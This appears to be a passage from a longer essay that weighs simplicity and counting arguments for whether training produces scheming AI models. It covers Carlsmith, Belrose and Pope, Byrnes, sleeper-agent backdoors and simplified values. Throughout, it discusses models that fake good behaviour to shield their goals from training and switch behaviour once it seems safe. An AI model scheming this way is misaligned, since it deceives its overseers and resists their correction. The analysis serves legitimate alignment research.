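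Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, then tries to estimate how much simpler. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer that did without one of these concepts would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward well enough to fake them. A simpler goal can save only on the parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

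Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on how simplicity affects SGD. If simpler algorithms do better only because they free capacity for other work, saving 50 parameters should make no difference. But Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that the probability of SGD selecting a model depends on the model's simplicity. If every extra bit halved that probability, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith doesn't take Hubinger's assumption for granted, and the evidence on SGD and the Bayesian posterior is too mixed to support such an exact relationship.

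Carlsmith points out that a schemer also has to work out why reward is useful to it and when to stop behaving well. If this takes even 50 more parameters than honest behaviour does, the schemer's simplicity advantage disappears.

He also doubts the argument because of the goals it predicts. If SGD strongly favoured simplicity and the path of training didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, provided that hydrogen was the simplest target in its world model, which seems unlikely to him. One could answer that training makes some concepts easier to turn into goals, much as old features are easier to reuse in the diagonal network. But this would also make honest models more likely, because the intended goal is among the concepts that come up most in training.

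Scheming is meant to protect a model's goal from training, but it may not work if SGD keeps pushing towards simpler goals. SGD would then go on changing the goal even while the model performs perfectly, unless the goal is already as simple as it can be. The simulated mouse gives this worry a little experimental support, since its LLC kept falling after its policy had more or less settled. A simplicity bias strong enough to create schemers might therefore also prevent them from keeping their goals, and a model that understood this would have less reason to scheme.

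### Can we just count the goals?

According to a related argument that doesn't rely on simplicity, many more goals would lead to scheming than wouldn't, so we should expect training to produce a goal that does. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. The network still worked on new problems, although counting these functions would lead us to expect it to be useless on them.

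They also rule out the explanation that networks can't represent functions that generalise badly. Other researchers had trained networks on a loss that rewarded failure on unseen data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. They were often close in parameter space to the good solutions that SGD normally finds.

Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability just because we know of no reason to favour one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord across a circle and want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through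 it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. A "random" chord has no meaning until we say how it is chosen, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

The best reply to the addition example comes from Steven Byrnes, who argues in a comment on the essay that it counts the wrong things. Counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent, he says, as long as we count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. If programs are 20,000 bits long and the rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 19,900 can be anything, so 2¹⁹⁹⁰⁰ programs contain the rule. A table of 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits, which leaves about 5,800 free. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber programs with the table by a factor of more than 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, and this count correctly predicts that the network will generalise. Randomly drawn networks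 tend to be simple for the same reason.

This reply saves the counting argument by making it depend on simplicity. The number of schemer-like goals alone no longer matters, because each goal has to be weighted by how many programs or parameter settings produce it. That returns us to Carlsmith's question of how much simpler a schemer would be, which is difficult to measure in a real network.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. One of their reasons is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that it is safe to do so. They put the chance of scheming emerging by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Sleeper agents show that this bias isn't much of an obstacle when training rewards the sudden change, since a short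 tag is enough to switch the model's behaviour. But they don't show that a model would learn such a switch without being rewarded for it, which is the case Belrose and Pope have in mind.

Their parody of the simplicity argument is less convincing. They suggest that an overfitted network could be very simple outside the training set, for example by always giving the same answer there, so we should expect a preference for simplicity to cause overfitting. But such a network still has to store the training answers or find some way to tell training inputs from others, and for addition that takes far more bits than storing the rule for adding.

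### What a few extra examples can do

A more practical objection to counting came up in the discussion under the essay. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Putting the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach the agent to collect it, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted the new episodes.

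This is evidence that a small amount of data can separate a simple wrong goal from the intended one, but the agent was far too limited to scheme. Byrnes worries about models capable enough to recognise that giving the right answers serves whatever goal they have. For such a model, every goal fits the training data, including the extra episodes, so adding more episodes wouldn't help distinguish the goals.

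The post on Bertrand's paradox takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that counting arguments should make us less sure what goals an AI will have, but not that they justify a high probability of disaster. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space we could reasonably choose. The reply was that legs are also rare among the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as clever as a mouse, yet evolution often produces legs. We can infer little from how rare something is in the whole space unless we also know how the selection works.

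### Simple rules and complicated values

A bias towards simplicity could give a model the wrong values without making it deceptive. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that a model might learn a simplified version of the values we want even if the training data specify those values perfectly. They say human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A rough rule that gives the right answer in most cases is simpler, and the free-energy formula favours the simpler solution when there are too few examples to justify the more accurate one.

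Suppose one exception matters in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, ignoring it adds 5 nats of loss each time, and learning it raises the LLC by 5. The extra loss averages 0.005 nats per conversation, and the formula favours learning the exception after about 9,100 conversations. If the exception matters in only 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the formula favours learning it after about 1.4 million.

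The switch comes after only about 9 relevant conversations in the first case and about 14 in the second. The delay comes mostly from how rarely the exception turns up, so a developer who knew about it could add a few examples, much as with the coin. Developers can't do this for exceptions they haven't thought of. More complicated exceptions also take more relevant examples to learn. If learning the exception that matters in 1 of every 1,000 conversations raised the LLC by 500 instead of 5, the switch would come after about 1.4 million conversations, of which about 1,400 would be relevant.

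Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that SGD makes this kind of trade-off, citing the transformers that learned ridge regression before memorising their training tasks. They acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters a Bayesian would consider most probable. They extend the argument from linear regression to human values by analogy, without experimental evidence. The analogy is also awkward, because the simpler solution in that experiment was the one that worked on new tasks. The mouse example fits their concern better, since the simpler policy there was the unwanted one.

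One objection raised in online discussion is that a preference for simplicity pushes neither towards nor away from human values, and results in both directions fit this objection. A model that learns general rules might find harmful ways to reach a badly specified target, while a model that learns less general rules might memorise good behaviour for familiar situations and go wrong in new ones.

The objection seems right as a claim about simplicity in general, since the formula has no term for values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues need only a narrower claim, that the behaviour we want is more complex than some tempting approximation to it. This is plausible for a network that starts from random parameters, but much less clear for a pretrained language model, whose training data already covers most of the exceptions that the approximation leaves out. Carlsmith's point about goals applies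 here too. Once a model has the full concept of decent behaviour, including the exceptions, using it may add hardly any more complexity than using a crude version.

One could test this by teaching a rule with exceptions of varying length and frequency to both a pretrained model and a randomly initialised one. If pretraining removes most of the added difficulty of learning longer exceptions, the pretrained model should learn them from about as few examples as the short ones.
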